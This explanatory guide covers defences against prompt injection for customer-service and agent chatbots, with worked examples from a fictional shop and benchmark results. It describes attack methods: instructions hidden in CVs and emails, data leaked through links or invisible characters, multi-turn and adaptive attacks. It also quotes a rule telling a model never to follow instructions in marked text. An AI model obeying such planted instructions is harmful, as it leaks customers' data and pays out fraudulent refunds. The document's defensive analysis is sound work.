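|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | An instruction to give him the top rating | Yes | 1 | 120 |
| Bea | A forklift licence she doesn't have | Yes | 8 | 45 |
| Carl | A copy of the job advertisement | Yes | 15 | 18 |
| Dina | A list of skills | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| Ewa | A list of skills behind her photo | No | 17 | 26 |
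| Farah | A description of her photo for blind readers | Yes, wrongly | 6 | 5 |
| Gus | Sample text from a template | Yes, wrongly | 61 | 60 |
| Hana | Part of a watermark from a file converter | Yes, wrongly | 111 | 110 |

If the model reads everything and nobody checks, Adam, Bea and Ewa get three interviews that should have gone to other people. Rejecting all seven flagged applicants removes Adam and Bea, but it also denies Farah an interview she had earned. Ewa still gets hers because the detector missed her hidden text.

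If the model reads only the visible page, the first 20 include Farah and Carl but not Adam, Bea or Ewa. Ewa's hidden list doesn't help her, even though nobody found it. A manager opens two flagged files instead of seven. The manager sees that Farah's hidden text describes a photo and clears the file without contacting her. She asks Carl about his, and he says a careers website told him to paste in the advertisement. His place on the list depends on what the page shows, so she interviews him whether or not she believes him. Pellow's asks everyone it interviews to bring any licence they claim, which would catch a false claim whether it was hidden or visible.

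## Limiting what a deceived chatbot can do

Eventually, a planted instruction or an invented story will deceive the model. An operator can prepare by limiting in advance the harm the bot could do. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for programmers, gives the rule of thumb that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything it can do at a user's request, and that the model can also do any of those things by mistake.

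### Listing what each tool can do

Pellow's starts with a list of the support bot's tools.

| Tool | What it reads | What it changes | Can Pellow's undo it? | Whose rights it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Product descriptions and the returns policy | Nothing | Nothing to undo | Nobody's, since the pages are public |
| Order lookup | One customer's orders and address | Nothing | No, if the details reach a stranger | The logged-in customer's |
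| Change of contact email | The address on file | Who can recover the account | Yes, for the few days that the reversal link works | The logged-in customer's, with approval from the old address |
| Transcript | The saved chat | Sends an email | No | The shop's, because the email goes out under its name |
| Refund | The order, delivery date and earlier refunds | Moves the shop's money | Only if the customer pays it back | The shop's |

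Ruth may see her own orders, so the lookup tool can run with her rights, and a deceived model can then reach only what she could see herself. But no customer has the right to take money from the shop's account, so the refund tool has to use the shop's rights, which cover every order and any amount. The tool's own code must therefore set its limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise states that a valid credential doesn't determine which actions an agent may take.

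The list also shows which tools the bot could do without. If only a few customers a week change their email address through the chat, the bot can link to the account page instead, which leaves Pellow's with one fewer tool to defend.

### Six designs that separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably safe with current models. They propose six designs for agents with narrower jobs. Each design must prevent untrusted text that a model has read from triggering a harmful action.

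In an **action selector** design, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions, and the result goes to the customer without passing back through the model. If a customer asks where her lamp is, the model picks "show latest order" and the server displays the tracking page. The model never reads delivery notes or reviews, so text planted there can't influence it. A customer can still get it to pick any action on the list, so each action has to be safe for the logged-in customer to run. The model also can't answer questions about the result, such as which of two parcels holds the lamp, because it never receives the contents of the tracking page.

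In the **plan-then-execute** design, the model can use tool results, but it must choose its tool calls before it sees any. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to his boss, and the assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add another call or change the recipient, though it can change the email's text. The design doesn't protect against attacks by the user, because the plan is based on the user's message. It also works poorly for tasks where the next step depends on the last result, such as offering a replacement lamp only if the warehouse has one.

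The **map and reduce** design scores each CV in a separate model call and leaves the comparison to ordinary code. It works for other documents too, and would let Pellow's bring back the review summaries it lost when it removed reviews from the document store. The model could read each review in a separate call and tick boxes on a fixed list, such as "too dim" or "arrived broken", and code could count the ticks. A hostile review can make the model tick the wrong boxes for that review, but its author could do the same by writing an ordinary dishonest review. The summary will miss any complaint not on the list, and a lamp with 200 reviews needs 200 calls.

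A chatbot can be split into two models with separate rights. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing what they contain. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that an injection then cannot add a tool call, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan still uses that answer. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which is then sent as planned. The privileged model also has to plan without seeing the untrusted text, which rules out tasks where it must react to what a document contains.

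In the **code-then-execute** pattern, the privileged model writes a short program that calls the tools and passes untrusted text to quarantined models. A program can express more than a list of calls, and other software can trace where each value in it came from. Planted text can still change the content of messages the program sends, and the privileged model must be able to write a correct program without seeing the data.

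With **context minimisation**, the software deletes the customer's words once the model has turned them into a request. If someone asks for a quote on a car and adds an argument for a huge discount, the model first turns the message into a database query for current offers. It then writes the reply from the query's results alone, so the argument can't affect the reply directly, though it can still affect the query. The reply also can't address anything else the customer mentioned. Discussing the designs of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison says he is slightly confused by this one, but concludes that it works if none of the original wording can end up in the data that comes back.

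### The customer service case

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the designs to ten invented products, including a support bot for a furniture shop. It answers questions from the shop's documents, files returns, schedules installations and cancels orders, all of which customers could do on the website. The documents contain no reviews, so the risk of planted text is low, and the shop can presumably trace any that appears to an employee. The bot must not reach other customers' orders, which the shop can ensure by tying each conversation to one customer's login.

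The remaining injections are in the customer's own messages. An attacker might trick an honest customer into pasting a prompt that makes the bot fetch the customer's data and leak it through a link or image. A customer might also get the bot to write something embarrassing and publish a screenshot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues regard keeping the bot on the subject of furniture as the largest problem and consider three defences.

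The simplest safeguard for a furniture store's chatbot is a classifier that decides whether a message is about furniture. It gives one answer for the whole message, so a customer can get an unrelated request through by including it with a question about sofas.

A stricter defence, a form of action selector, compares the message with a list of requests that an honest customer might make. The software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. If the match is close enough, the software carries out the request and sends the result to the customer. It can't handle honest requests that nobody anticipated. An attacker can craft a message whose embedding matches a listed request, but this should do little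 harm as long as the software runs the listed request and ignores the customer's wording, because every request on the list is presumably safe.

The last defence applies when a model has to summarise or format the result. The software first removes the customer's message from the model's input, so the message can't make the model put private data into a link.

The case does not cover customers who lie to get money. A refund request for a cracked lamp belongs on the list whether or not the lamp is cracked, so none of the three defences would stop a false request. The shop therefore still needs the limits in its refund tool.

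By their own analysis, six of the ten products keep a clear weakness even in the strongest design:

- The file assistant may move a hostile file to the wrong place.
- The database assistant relies on classifiers that an attacker can fool.
- The email assistant may send out private data hidden in a reply.
- The product recommender may count a dishonest review.
- The CV screener may overstate an applicant's experience.
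- The medication chatbot may leave out a warning in the leaflet.

For two more, the furniture shop's bot and a programming assistant, they describe an attack that remains possible but is unlikely or probably harmless. They name no remaining weakness for the medical diagnosis bot, whose final design accepts symptoms only in fixed fields, or for the booking assistant, whose final design they don't assess. Most of the remaining weaknesses let an attacker spoil one answer, but the email assistant's is worse because it can expose whatever the assistant has read.

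### Tracking where each piece of data came from

Researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, the best-known version of code then execute, in 2025. It addresses a flaw in the two-model design, which Willison had proposed. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits the researchers with finding the flaw.

Suppose a warehouse manager at Pellow's asks an assistant to send the day's delivery list to the courier, whose address is in that morning's emails. One of those emails, from Tom, tells any AI reading it to give his address as the courier's. With two models, the plan stays correct (find the email, extract the address, send the list), but the quarantined model extracts Tom's address, so he gets the list.

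In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the manager's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. An address taken from an email keeps the email's tag. Before each tool call, a small piece of code called a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. Pellow's policy could allow the assistant to send the list only to addresses in Pellow's supplier records. With that policy, the assistant would stop and ask the manager about Tom's address.

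#### What the tracking costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own competing system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59, but some attacks on it succeeded. The adaptation may have caused some of CaMeL's task failures.

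Garby, Gordon and Sands reran the benchmark's banking tasks with two newer models in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). With the policies switched off, CaMeL completed 69% of the ordinary runs, and five of 622 attacks succeeded. With them on, no attack succeeded in 588 runs, but the completion rate fell to 37.5%. In these tests, most of the protection came from separating CaMeL's two models, and the policies removed a small remaining risk. About two thirds of the attacks were easy to stop because they needed a tool that the plan would never have included. The suite has only 16 ordinary tasks, so the completion rates are rough.

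Garby and colleagues built their own agent, which lets the planning model mark certain uses of untrusted data as acceptable before it reads any. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the ordinary runs. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models, both on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking can't distinguish a legitimate file from a malicious one when the user has asked the agent to follow whatever instructions the file contains.

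CaMeL also needs more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, so the bill from the model provider would be roughly 2.8 times as high.

#### Gaps in the tracking

Garby and colleagues found ways for data to escape CaMeL's tags. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes", then changes it to "no" if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as private only when the program makes the change. If the balance is high, the variable stays unmarked, although its value reveals that the balance isn't low. The researchers' own system has a computer-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak.

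Tags can also disappear between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL without extra policies, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the outsider too. The remedy is to pass instructions and data separately. Across a wider set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the remedy. Losing tags between agents rarely mattered in those tests, but the applicant example shows that an attacker can exploit it.

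#### Where companies use it

Microsoft has released a related system, FIDES, as an experimental feature of its toolkit for building agents. In FIDES, each piece of data carries labels for trust and secrecy, which the software checks before a tool runs (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on trial support in GitHub's command-line coding assistant and in the connector that gives agents access to GitHub. These releases are all for programmers rather than customer service teams.

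By default, the toolkit treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If Pellow's forgot to label the tool that returns delivery notes, the toolkit would treat a customer's note as the shop's own text. Once untrusted text enters a conversation, the toolkit treats everything later in that run as untrusted unless the programmer removes the untrusted text, so it may block harmless actions.

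CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. That suits the warehouse manager but not the public chat at Pellow's, where the customer may be the attacker. Data-flow tracking is more useful to the shop in the assistants its staff use to read tickets and emails than in the bot that handles refunds.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta from data theft to harmful actions. An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check.

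The support bot at Pellow's has all three, since it reads strangers' messages, opens order records and pays refunds. Meta describes a similar case, a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details. Meta would have a person confirm every booking or payment, and would stop the assistant from visiting web addresses it had composed itself. The traveller can confirm these actions because the traveller is the likely victim. At Pellow's, Tom would confirm a refund to himself, so the refund code or staff must do the check.

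*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a blog series, objected to Meta's diagram marking every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security. An agent without access to such systems might, for example, work in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

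Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but applying the rule then depends on judging which systems are sensitive. A bot that reads reviews and edits product pages holds no private data, yet it could change a lamp's price to £1, so Pellow's would have to count the product pages as sensitive. The rule also gives operators little help in choosing between customer service designs, because almost any useful support bot has all three properties. Its main use there is to make the operator name the check that allows the bot to act. Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available while no defence reliably stops prompt injection.

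Meta allows an agent to change its pair of properties during a session. For example, it can search the web first, then lose outside communication before it opens private records. If the bot at Pellow's could search the web on behalf of visitors, the server would have to turn off web search at login. The server should also start a new conversation then, because an instruction planted in a web page would otherwise stay in the text the model reads, and the bot can still pay refunds.

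### Choosing what a person approves

Human approval is worthwhile when an action is hard to undo, happens rarely, and depends on something a person can judge and code can't. A damage claim on a £120 lamp meets all three conditions, and a person has to judge the photo. A refund for late delivery doesn't, because code can check the delivery date. A change to the contact email on Ruth's account goes to her for approval instead, because staff can't know what she wants.

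Staff who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. Suppose the bot at Pellow's proposes 2,000 actions a day, including address changes and transcripts, and five of them are frauds. Checking every action for 30 seconds would take nearly 17 hours. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.75% of the time and would rarely hear about the mistakes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn about mental fatigue and add that people stop reading requests that annoy them. Willison points out that fatigue affects even experts. Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

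If the chatbot refers only damage claims and refunds above £50, staff may have 15 cases a day to review, which would take an hour and a quarter at five minutes each. Code can allow or refuse the other actions automatically.

An approver can also be misled, so the screen should show records rather than the model's account of them. For the £120 lamp, it would show the order, the delivery date, the photo, earlier claims by the same customer, the exact amount, the card that will receive it and the rule that sent the case to staff. The customer's own words can appear below, labelled as such. Microsoft recommends that approval dialogs highlight where untrusted data came from, or what information is about to reach new people and who they are. It concedes that its toolkit's approval requests are still coarse.

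Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a chatbot's reply can carry stolen data in invisible characters, which even a careful reader would miss. Software has to strip those characters before anyone approves the message.

### Capping the refunds

Suppose Pellow's grows to 10,000 chats a day, 1% of them are hostile, and 5% of the hostile ones lead to an undeserved refund. With the £50 limit per order, the expected loss is at most 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × £50 = £250 a day, or £91,250 a year. Most of it would come from false damage claims, since the refund code rejects late requests and repeat refunds.

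Pellow's also caps automatic refunds at £2,000 a day, enough for 40 refunds of £50. If the 100 hostile chats succeed or fail independently, more than ten will succeed on only about one day in 87, and 40 practically never will. The cap matters when the chats' outcomes aren't independent, for example if someone posts a story that works every time or a vendor's update drops one of the checks. The table compares the possible losses. In its first column, the bot refunds whole orders, which average £300 in this example.

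| Day | No limits | £50 limit per order | £50 limit and £2,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 100 hostile chats succeed | £1,500 | £250 | £250 |
| A story that always works spreads, and all 100 succeed | £30,000 | £5,000 | £2,000 |
| The story attracts 1,000 hostile chats, and all succeed | £300,000 | £50,000 | £2,000 |

A limit per customer reduces the ordinary loss of £250, which is well below the daily cap and so isn't reduced by it. Pellow's already sends any second damage claim from one account within a year to staff. It should also count claims by payment card and delivery address, because a dishonest customer can open a new account in a minute.

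Refunds to honest customers count toward the same cap. If 40 honest customers a day get £25 each (£1,000 in total) and fraud takes £250, £750 of the cap is left, which an attacker could use up on purpose. Requests above the cap should therefore go to staff instead of failing, with a message that tells the customer when to expect an answer. A named manager can raise the cap in advance for January, when people return Christmas presents, but the bot must have no tool for doing so.

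A £2,000 daily cap on refunds can fail if the software reads the day's total and then pays in a separate step. If the total is £1,950, 50 simultaneous chats may all pass the check and pay out £50 each, bringing the total to £4,450. The software has to check the total and add the new refund in a single step, before it pays. If the total resets at midnight, an attacker can take £2,000 just before and £2,000 just after, so the count should cover the previous 24 hours. Data-flow tracking doesn't replace this counter. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a CaMeL policy receives one tool call, its arguments and their tags, so it has no running total unless a programmer supplies one. The counter should also run separately from the refund tool, so that a faulty update to the tool doesn't remove both limits.

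Tools that move no money need caps as well. A customer rarely looks up more than a few orders in one chat, so the server can stop the lookup tool after 20 lookups. If the shop normally handles 20 email changes a day, the server can hold further changes after 60 in a day until someone investigates the increase. If the tool lacked a check, as Meta's recovery tool did, a stranger could then take over at most 60 accounts that day before someone investigated.

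## Choosing prompts, model training and filters

The caps at Pellow's limit how much a manipulated bot can give away. The vendor can also make the bot harder to manipulate by writing better instructions, choosing a model with better training, or adding filters that inspect text and actions before they take effect. The estimated loss of £250 a day was based on 5% of hostile chats succeeding, so a defence that halved this rate would save about £125 a day. The defence is worthwhile only if it costs less than that and doesn't turn away too many honest customers.

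### Stricter instructions and marked text

Prompt hardening means rewriting the system prompt, or a tool's description, to spell out what the bot must refuse. It takes little effort, but its results are uneven. In the plugin experiments of Kaya and colleagues, rewritten tool instructions stopped 40% to 75% of attacks, though stricter system prompts sometimes backfired. In the airline tests, attacks usually worked within four tries even when the software repeated the rules before every reply. A vendor therefore has to test each new wording with the shop's own tools.

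Marking makes outsiders' text look different from the operator's. The software can put the text between tags, replace its spaces with an unusual character, or encode it, and the system prompt tells the model never to follow instructions in marked text. If the software uses tags, it must delete any copy of the tag from the outsider's text, or the outsider could end the marked section early. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) reported that marking cut the success rate of indirect attacks from over 50% to under 2% on the models of the time. David C recommends marking as a way to make injection harder, but not as a complete fix.

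Google's researchers tested several published defences on Gemini. SecurityBrief US reports that these greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but worked less well against adaptive ones, in which attackers know about the defences and adjust to them.

### Training a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known training method, developed at OpenAI. The researchers wrote artificial conversations with instructions from sources of different rank. If a user's request was compatible with the operator's instructions, such as a request for an answer in Spanish, the example showed the model obeying. If the two conflicted, the example showed the reply the model would have given without the lower-ranking instruction. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks much better, including kinds the examples didn't cover, but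 it also refused some harmless requests.

Providers now train models on attacks generated by software. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate prompt injections that tried to extract sensitive information, then trained Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. The company reports that this lowered the attack success rate without significantly reducing performance on ordinary tasks.

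Choosing the model gives an operator this protection only if the software assigns each piece of text the correct message role. Ranking instructions also helps only when they conflict. If Tom falsely says that he missed the 30-day deadline because he was in hospital, his claim doesn't conflict with the shop's instructions, and the model still has to decide whether to believe him.

### Filters on messages, replies and tool calls

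Most filters are classifiers. Input filters check customer messages, retrieved passages and tool results before the model acts on them. Output filters check replies before customers receive them, and tool-call filters check the actions the model proposes.

David C is wary of any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection. He is also wary of input filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Trained classifiers have the same problem to a lesser degree, and general-purpose ones did badly on real CVs.

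Tool calls are easier to judge, because there are far fewer kinds of action than ways to phrase a request. But if a rule is clear enough to write down, such as refunding only the card used for the payment, ordinary code enforces it better than a classifier. The classifier is useful for judging what code can't, such as the wording of an email that an employee's AI assistant is about to send.

Filters can also work in layers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes probes, small detectors that inspect tool results for planted instructions. In some products a second classifier blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. If the same attacks tend to fool both, the two layers will stop fewer attacks than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

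### What attackers achieved in 2025

Security researchers distrust low attack success rates because attackers can try repeatedly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a public competition that tested 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which just over 60,000, or about 3%, made an agent break its rules. Even so, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

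*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including marking, extra training and filters, using attacks adapted to each one. Reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had used fixed lists of attacks, so they showed only that the defences stopped those attacks.

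### Results from late 2026

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, now regularly runs such competitions with model makers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one in which attackers planted instructions in the emails, documents and code that agents read. Gray Swan builds a benchmark from the successful attacks. The version that Anthropic reported in September had 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which covered writing code, using tools and controlling a computer through its screen. The list of attacks is fixed, and they were chosen because they worked on several models.

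| Model | After 1 try | After 10 tries | After 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attacks succeeded within 15 tries 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. These differences are large, but Anthropic notes that the other companies' models may or may not have had extra safeguards running during the test. The Claude models had general safety filters but none specific to prompt injection.

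Attack success rates from different months don't compare well because the benchmark changed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 tries, on the version used in July. The same model scored 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed how it ran the models. On the July version, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time.

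In an older result, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% after one try, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, as they were in the airline tests. An operator who knows only the one-try rate, p, can use 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ as a rough upper limit on the success rate after k tries.

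#### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic also tested its models against Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failed attacks. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models, using the same scenarios as the test, then ran it unchanged on the new models, including Fable 5.1. For web browsing, Anthropic instead used attacks that people had developed against Opus 4.7. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1.

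| Task | Tries per scenario | Successful tries without injection filters | Successful tries with them | Scenarios broken without them | Scenarios broken with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, older Shade | 200 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Writing code, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer by its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
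| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.6% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The filters stopped more than three quarters of the successful coding attacks, but with 200 tries the stronger attacker still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios. In the browser test, the filters stopped every attack, though zero successes in 110 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

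Most of the coding failures happened because Fable 5.1's filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests passes the requests it catches to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter diverted about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on a reply from Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A shop that switches to a cheaper or older model when its usual one is busy has the same weakness, and should ask its vendor which models might answer customers.

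A more expensive model isn't always more resistant. Without filters, 91% of the stronger attacker's tries succeeded on Opus 5 but 19% on Sonnet 5, which comes from a cheaper line of models. Opus 5 did better on the July benchmark, where its attack success rate after 15 tries was 2.0%, compared with 5.9% for Sonnet 5.

#### What the other makers publish

OpenAI updated its results for GPT-5.6 in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the version of GPT-5.6. These rates are averages per attempt, so they don't show how likely an attacker is to succeed after many tries.

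In June, VentureBeat reported that neither Google nor Meta included a prompt-injection figure in its system cards. PromptArmor, the security company behind *FrontierBreach*, says its own test is the only one known to have broken the Carbon version of Google's newer Gemini 4. If that is right, Carbon withstood every other published test, but PromptArmor has an obvious interest in the claim.

#### How much of this applies to customer service

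None of these tests covers customer service. The closest is the tool-use part of the Gray Swan benchmark, where no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 tries. That result is encouraging for a bot that reads reviews or tickets and for the assistant that summarises tickets for staff, but it is much weaker evidence of how a bot would handle customers who lie.

The results for lying customers are worse, with about one attack in five still working in tests of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5. OpenAI defines a direct attack as a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions, so a false story about a hospital may not count as one. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A model can therefore get better at ignoring planted commands while becoming slightly more likely to believe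 a customer who says the manager agreed.

Conversations also give attackers more chances than single messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models without any filters by Cisco, which sells security products. On GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time in a single message and 24.7% when spread over several messages. On Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. Cisco's categories include hate speech, so many of these attacks were probably jailbreaks rather than attempts to cheat an operator. Persistence probably also helps customers cheat operators, because a customer who meets one refusal can try another story.

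Customer service bots often run on small, fast models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that one such model, Claude Haiku 5.5, largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers. It did worse than the larger models on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly at controlling a screen, which a shop's bot doesn't do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that employees paste in themselves. Pasted text normally arrives in the user role, so the model has some reason to treat it as the employee's own words. Staff at Pellow's should open tickets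 through the shop's assistant, which can label them correctly, rather than pasting them into a chat.

### Whether a model can become immune

Model makers have made progress. On the September benchmark, attackers given ten tries succeeded 3.6% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.7% against Fable 5.1, which came out weeks later. Anthropic notes that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know how the target works and repeated failures may expose them. The makers don't claim that training is enough, and Google presents it as one layer among several. Training that stops most attacks is useful even if it never stops all of them.

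David C doesn't dispute that rates can fall, but he argues that training can't create the boundary a model lacks, so some wording may still defeat it however low the rate. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, a summer 2026 article in The Decoder. The article also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's September tests, which used 110 new scenarios, attacks on the same model succeeded in seven without filters and in none with them.

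The two sides differ mainly over whether a low success rate for today's attackers predicts a low rate for better ones. In the coding tests, both versions of Shade attacked the same models on the same 40 tasks, so their results can be compared directly. Against Opus 5 without filters, the older version succeeded in 2.7% of tries and the stronger version in 91%, which favours David C. The 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 handled without a failure favour the makers, but less than they seem to, because Shade had trained on older models and the cybersecurity filter had already removed most of the requests, perhaps including the most dangerous ones.

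Better evidence would come from outsiders who train an attacker against the current model, with its filters on, and publish the attacker's success rate as they increase their effort tenfold and then 100-fold. If the rate stayed close to zero through several generations of models, operators could reasonably treat the remaining risk as small, though this would not guarantee security. If each stronger attacker restored a high rate, as happened with Opus 5, operators should treat every published figure as temporary.

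Both sides would limit what the model can do, so an operator doesn't have to wait for the answer. David C quotes the rule that when a model reads text from some party, its rights should drop to that party's. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

### What filters would cost at Pellow's

Suppose Pellow's has 10,000 chats a day, of which 100 are hostile, and is considering an input filter. Assume the filter flags 80 of the 100, about the share of successful coding attacks on Opus 5 that Anthropic's probes stopped. That is a generous assumption for a shop, where many hostile customers just tell a plausible lie. The number of honest customers the filter flags depends on its false-alarm rate.

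| False-alarm rate | Honest chats flagged per day | Hostile chats flagged per day | Share of flagged chats that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of chats | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| 1% of chats | 99 | 80 | 55% |
| 1% of messages, with six messages per chat | 579 | 80 | 88% |

A vendor who advertises a 1% false-alarm rate may mean either of the last two rows, so Pellow's has to ask whether the rate is per message or per chat. The share also depends on how rare attacks are. If only ten chats a day were hostile, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate per chat would flag about 100 honest customers and eight hostile ones.

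Anthropic publishes no false-alarm rate with its injection results. Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05% for its predecessor, but those were the model's own refusals of questions on sensitive subjects. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for dangerous topics trigger in under 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. Neither figure can be used to predict how an injection filter would treat people asking about lamps. Pellow's can find out by running the filter for two weeks without letting it block anything and reading what it flags.

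With a 1% rate per chat, staff would have to check 179 flagged chats a day. At five minutes each, that is about 15 hours of work to prevent at most £200 of the expected £250 in fraud. A filter that ended the chat instead would need no staff but would turn away 99 honest customers a day. A better option would be for a flag to remove the bot's account tools for the rest of that chat and send any refund request to staff. If one customer in five asks for an action that needs those tools, about 20 honest customers a day would have to wait, and the others would notice nothing.

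The model provider's bill also depends on where the check happens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens. If the filter is a model at that price and reads 3,000 tokens per check, checking all 60,000 customer messages would cost $1,440 a day, while checking only the 2,000 actions the bot proposes would cost $48. A small classifier would be far cheaper in both cases, but checking every message would still cost 30 times as much as checking only the actions. Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuide, at about $0.40 a conversation, would cost $4,000 a day.

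| Defence | Cost | Delay | Honest customers affected | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Staff time; about $240 a day to repeat 500 tokens of rules before each of 60,000 replies at Fable 5.2's price | Hardly any | A few, if the rules are too broad | False stories; misuse of a tool for something close to its normal job |
| Marking outsiders' text | Almost nothing | None | Probably very few | Adaptive attacks; any text that the software forgets to mark |
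| A model with better training | The difference in price | Depends on the model | Those whose harmless requests it refuses | False stories; persistent attackers |
| Input filter | A check on every message | None, if it runs while the model starts its reply | 99 a day at a 1% rate per chat | Attacks that read like ordinary messages |
| Output filter | A check on every reply | The customer waits for the whole reply, unless the filter checks it in pieces | Those whose harmless replies it blocks | Harmful actions that don't show in the reply |
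| Tool-call filter | A check on every action | A short pause before each action | Only those who ask for an action | Actions that look normal, such as a refund for a false damage claim |

An input filter that runs alongside the model has to finish before any tool runs. Otherwise, the chatbot may issue a refund before the filter flags the request.

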